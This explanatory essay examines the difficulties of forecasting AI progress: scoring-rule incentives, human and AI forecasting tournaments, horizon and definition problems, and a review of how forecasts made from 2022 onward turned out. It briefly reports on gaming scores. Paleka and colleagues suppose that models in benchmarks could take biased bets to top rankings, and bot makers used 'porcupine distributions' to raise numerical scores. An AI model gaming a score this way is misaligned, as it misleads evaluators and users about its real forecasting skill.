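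This removes the sudden drop between the last prize and the next place, but it still rewards some risk. The expected square of a total equals the square of its average plus its variance, so a forecaster can raise her expected prize by making her score more variable. If she gains an average of 20 points per question with a standard deviation of 60 (invented figures), variance accounts for 64% of the expected square after 5 questions, 15% after 50 and 3% after 300. Metaculus therefore describes the rule as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

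Metaculus makes copying harder by hiding the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions. Its leaderboards add zero scores for anyone with fewer than 40 questions, so nobody can rank high on a few lucky forecasts. In a 2025 student contest with RAND, Metaculus (2025) set aside $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for commentary. The Metaculus Cup also offers prizes for the ten best comments, which can win even if their predictions turn out wrong. These prizes encourage forecasters to share their reasoning, but judges may reward an argument that is merely persuasive.

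Good Judgment Open does not appear to have announced a similar change. Under its long-standing published rule, it averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days on which they had an active forecast, so the problem of early resolution remains.

### Competitions between AI forecasters

The same incentives affect tests of language models, because developers want their model to come first and users tend to choose the winner. Paleka and colleagues apply Sempere and Lawsen's argument to questions that depend on a shared event, such as the 2024 US presidential election.

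For example, suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and each of many questions has a 90% chance of a yes if the first wins and 10% if the second does. A model that gives the honest probability of 50% on every question scores 0.25. A model biased toward the first candidate gives 90% on every question. It scores 0.09 on average if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, for an overall average of 0.41. That is much worse than 0.25, but the biased model still gets the better score half the time. When researchers compare many models with different biases, one of them is likely to be biased toward the actual result by chance.

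Paleka and colleagues recommend testing models over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking. They cite Sempere and Lawsen as evidence that the problem appears in human contests, but this overstates Sempere and Lawsen's result, which comes from simulations. Paleka and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current models bet in this way, since the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other.

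Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament offered $50,000 to the makers of AI forecasting bots and scored 297 questions. Each question was open for only an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored the forecasts standing when it closed, so early resolution and waiting for news mattered little. Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their Peer scores and gave some related questions less weight, which reduces the reward for a single lucky bet. The top ten bots still scored too closely to be clearly separated. On 99 shared questions, a team of human professionals beat a team of ten leading bots by 1.25 points per question, which could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

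Some bot makers found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. On numerical questions, the score depends on how much probability a forecaster concentrates around the correct value. If the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot could put all its probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution". Humans, who draw their forecasts on a screen, could not easily do the same. When Metaculus discovers the trick, it converts the question to a format that accepts only whole numbers.

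## Why is AI progress hard to forecast?

Sempere's November 2023 post, written with early input from Misha Yagudin, describes several obstacles to forecasting AI. For example, some questions can't be scored for decades, and the answers to others depend on what "human-level" means, problems that a better scoring rule doesn't solve.

### Long horizons

Forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and learning from their mistakes. Someone who answers one-month questions can do this dozens of times in a few years, but someone who answers ten-year questions might do it only three or four times in a career. Forecasters can also practise on past events with an app that hides what happened next, though Sempere considers such shortcuts imperfect.

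Practice on short-term questions may also teach forecasters that "things will change more slowly than you think", which is good advice about next month but may be bad advice about the next twenty years. A forecaster who has absorbed this advice may not know where her intuition comes from or when to stop trusting it. Sempere also suspected that forecasters had adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, much as startups had adapted to low interest rates.

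His example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another always says 0%. Each year without a catastrophe adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to the first forecaster's Brier score and nothing to the second's. The 0% forecaster therefore has the better score until the catastrophe happens, and there is an 82% chance that the first ten years pass without one.

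Sempere writes that when the catastrophe comes, after 50 years on average, the forecaster who gave it a 2% chance each year will have the poorer record. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, this is true only until the catastrophe strikes. If it strikes in year 50, her total is 49 × 0.0004 + 0.98² = 0.98, slightly better than the 1.00 of a forecaster who always said 0%. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily, would separate her clearly from a rival who always said 0.1%, at 4.9 against 7.0 (lower is again better), though that rival would also have led for the first 49 years.

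Some evidence of this pattern comes from a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change works well on such questions until something big happens.

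Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. Sempere quotes Tetlock, who said in 2015 that the accuracy of expert predictions in his research fell toward chance five years out. But Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead with a Brier score of 0.07. He thought this "isn't terrible", but the score alone doesn't prove much skill, because if 7.6% of a set of events happen, anyone who says 7.6% every time also scores 0.07.

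The longest comparison for AI comes from a Metaculus tournament commissioned by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In a June 2023 analysis, the foundation found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. Sempere was worried about much longer horizons.

### Defining the question

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a definition can matter. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Framing a question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training and the same data still disagree widely after agreeing on definitions, so better wording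 would remove only part of the disagreement.

Even technical quantities can be ambiguous. Sempere points out that both halves of computing power per dollar are unclear, though the ratio would be useful for estimating how large an AI model a company could train with $1 billion. The AI company Inflection raised about $1 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and paid them about as much for chips and data centres, so it is hard to say what the computing really cost. The measure of computing power depends on whether the numbers in each calculation have 64, 16 or 8 bits, and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. If switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles a chip's speed, these two choices can change the answer by a factor of four, which is four years of progress if the ratio doubles every two years.

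Questions about "leading labs" pose a different difficulty, because a list of today's leaders could leave out an important Chinese lab or a future upstart. Sempere's team counted any lab that, within the last two years, had done a training run using at least 1% as much computing as the largest run up to that time. He admits that this is inclusive. If the record grew fivefold each year, a lab that barely qualified could be 2,500 times below it two years later and still count. The definition also depends on good data about the largest training runs, which may not be available in future.

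Sempere's main remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, as CSET did for policy questions. Suppose forecasters put the probability of human-level AI by some date at 60%, 40% and 20% under three different definitions. The average, 40%, is less sensitive to a flaw in any one definition, and a rise to 50% next year would show that opinion had shifted. But the average is not the probability of any particular event. Someone also has to write and resolve three questions instead of one, forecasters may find near-duplicates dull, and adding questions does not make a phrase such as "disempowering humanity" less vague.

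A newer approach is to let experts decide later whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote uses another definition, based on top human performance.) The question resolves as yes if more than half of the institute's expert panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, although the post's heading gives 2050 as the median date without that condition.

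### Questions that resolve too late

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and a prize for predicting that AI will make everyone enormously rich would hardly matter if that happened. Sempere concludes that forecasters have an incentive to answer "no" to "will we get unimaginable wealth?"

The size of this effect depends on how much less the money is worth. Let q be the probability a forecaster believes, and w the value of a dollar to her if the event happens, compared with its value if it does not. If her payment depends on her Brier score, she does best by choosing the p that minimizes

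qw(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which gives

p = qw/(qw + 1 − q)

If a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of great wealth, and a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to her, her best report is 9%. A dollar would be worth nothing to her if humanity went extinct, so her best report for extinction is 0% whatever she believes.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict, because people may act on warnings. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody worries about it, but governments will reduce this to 5% if forecasters publish any figure of 10% or more. A forecast of 30% would lower the true chance to 5%, and a forecast of 5% would leave it at 30%, so no published forecast can be correct. Asking for the probability "if governments take no action" avoids the contradiction, but nobody can resolve that question if governments do act.

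Forecasters who predict short-term proxies, such as next year's scores on an AI benchmark, get quick feedback and can be paid while money still has its usual value. But it can remain unclear how the proxy relates to the outcome people care about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes this point about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. The problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on systems with millions of lines of code, so a high score does not imply that AI can automate AI research.

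Organizers can also ask forecasters to predict a later forecast, such as the probability of extinction that another group will give in a year. Someone who thinks the group is equally likely to say 10% or 30% should expect 20% on average. If the group will judge well, 20% is also a sensible estimate of the risk today. But a forecaster who believes the group will be too optimistic scores better by predicting the group's answer than by giving their own estimate of the risk. The expert panel's vote on AGI has the same weakness, as does a 2022 tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

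Some disagreements about AI produce no short-term questions to forecast. Sempere mentions debates in late 2021 involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned of catastrophe from AI. He had hoped the two sides would make large bets, but the pessimists' views implied too little about the near future to bet on. He doubted that forecasting could do much beyond pointing this out.

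### Decisions and missing hypotheses

Sempere thought forecasts were most valuable when someone needed them for a decision, and that this was rarely true of AI forecasts. The first questions in the Metaculus tournament were about how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030 and how much software would contribute to US GDP. He suggested asking whether particular safety research programmes would succeed, or whether funders would renew their support for particular organizations, though he thought these might make worse forecasting questions.

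Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a probability would change under different policies. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how the answers can mislead. For example, a government might pass a strict AI law because danger had become obvious. Accidents would then be more likely in the cases where the law passed, even if the law prevented some of them.

Sempere worries most that nobody has thought of the right hypothesis about AI. His earlier post *Just-in-time Bayesianism* illustrates this with a person who assumes that a coin lands tails either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each tail doubles the odds in favour of two-thirds, and each head halves them. If the coin is actually fair and lands tails in 55 of 100 tosses, the odds reach 2¹⁰ to 1, and the person becomes 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis.

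The proposed remedy is to start with a few hypotheses and search for more when they predict badly. The favoured hypothesis implies about 67 tails in 100 tosses. The observed 55 is about 2.5 standard deviations too few, which should prompt a search. If the person then thinks of a fair coin and recalculates using all the tosses, he will find that the results are 11 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the one he had favoured. The post explicitly leaves open how people come up with new hypotheses and how much initial probability to give them.

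As evidence that AI is this kind of subject, Sempere pointed out that observers in general, and MIRI in particular, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still thought switching to scenario planning would be a mistake, because it might assume even more about the future and offer no way of noticing that every scenario is wrong.

### Three ways forward

In the cheapest option, which Sempere calls a "Faustian bargain", a funder asks many short- and long-term questions about AI, waits for the short-term ones to resolve, and gives the most accurate forecasters more weight on the rest. This assumes that forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions will also be accurate on long-term ones, and later evidence is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks.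 Weighting by accuracy would therefore have changed the group's risk estimates very little, and nobody yet knows whether it would have improved them.

His second option is to write down competing hypotheses about AI, track the evidence for each, and add new hypotheses as they come up. People could also translate pundits' views into probabilities and listen less to pundits who turn out to be wrong. Sempere hoped this would let people anticipate developments six months to two years sooner.

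The third is to build better forecasting systems, starting from the decisions they should inform. Producing the forecasts has become much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. An organization can now afford forecasts on many questions, although someone still has to choose and define the questions. The bots may not help much with questions about AI itself, since Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress.

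Sempere thought forecasting "does OK" compared with alternatives such as books, think-tank reports, online discussion and deferring to well-known thinkers, none of which seemed great to him. He expected forecasting to do worse than a brilliant theorist on a good day, but better than most pundits.

### How the forecasts turned out

Results so far justify Sempere's caution but support only some of his reasons. The first of these results was available before he wrote. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus tournament had resolved, and Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers. Across all the questions, there was no evidence of bias in either direction. Some of the proxies were poor, as Sempere would have expected. One set of questions covered the world's top 500 supercomputers,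 which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made larger errors. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that later occurred, and experts gave them 24.6%. Three of the outcomes were scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

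These questions had fairly clear answers, so vague definitions cannot explain the errors. A habit of expecting slow change explains them better. In the tournament's climate questions, superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts on both climate and AI, which made them more accurate than experts on climate and less accurate on AI. Both groups still greatly overestimated carbon capture, so forecasters do not underestimate every technology.

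The olympiad result also needs a correction for timing. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) shows that even perfect forecasts look too low if people check them before the deadline. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening within ten years. After two years, about two will have happened, and anyone who looks only at those will see 10% forecasts that came true every time. On Metaculus, including 35 such questions among 2,018 raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

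Forecasts with a fixed date avoid this bias. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, made predictions for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
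| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well, but only a year ahead. They were also unusual, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Sempere had warned that the choice of forecasters can affect the answer, and noted that his own team expected more from AI than the Forecasting Research Institute's did. Within the survey, though, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

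Epoch AI suggests that the forecasts of real-world effects were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from, which supports Sempere's call for more systematic data collection. Poor data explains only part of the revenue error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth that many respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. The survey also included a question that could not be resolved, on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could manipulate people, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

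By 2026, AI capabilities were far ahead of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed that by July.

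Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, was about 2054. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude that November.

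These errors differ somewhat from the kind Sempere feared most, in which the forecaster has never considered the truth. The coin example describes that kind, and the rise of language models is still his best case of it. A forecaster who says 5% has considered the possibility but given it too little weight. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would continue, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The misses in 2026 also had a common cause, faster progress in AI, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors.

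Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to take 6 to 18 months. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Sempere's former teammate Eli Lifland co-wrote in 2025, was one of the most accurate predictions, although Sempere had thought scenarios might be worse than forecasting. It described AI taking over AI research within a few years, and Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described. Its political predictions were less accurate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that it had China centralizing its AI labs by mid-2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. An earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also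 co-wrote *AI 2027*, got much of the technology right but predicted far more AI propaganda than appeared. Nardo argues that politics and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that forecasters can't predict them by extending a trend line.
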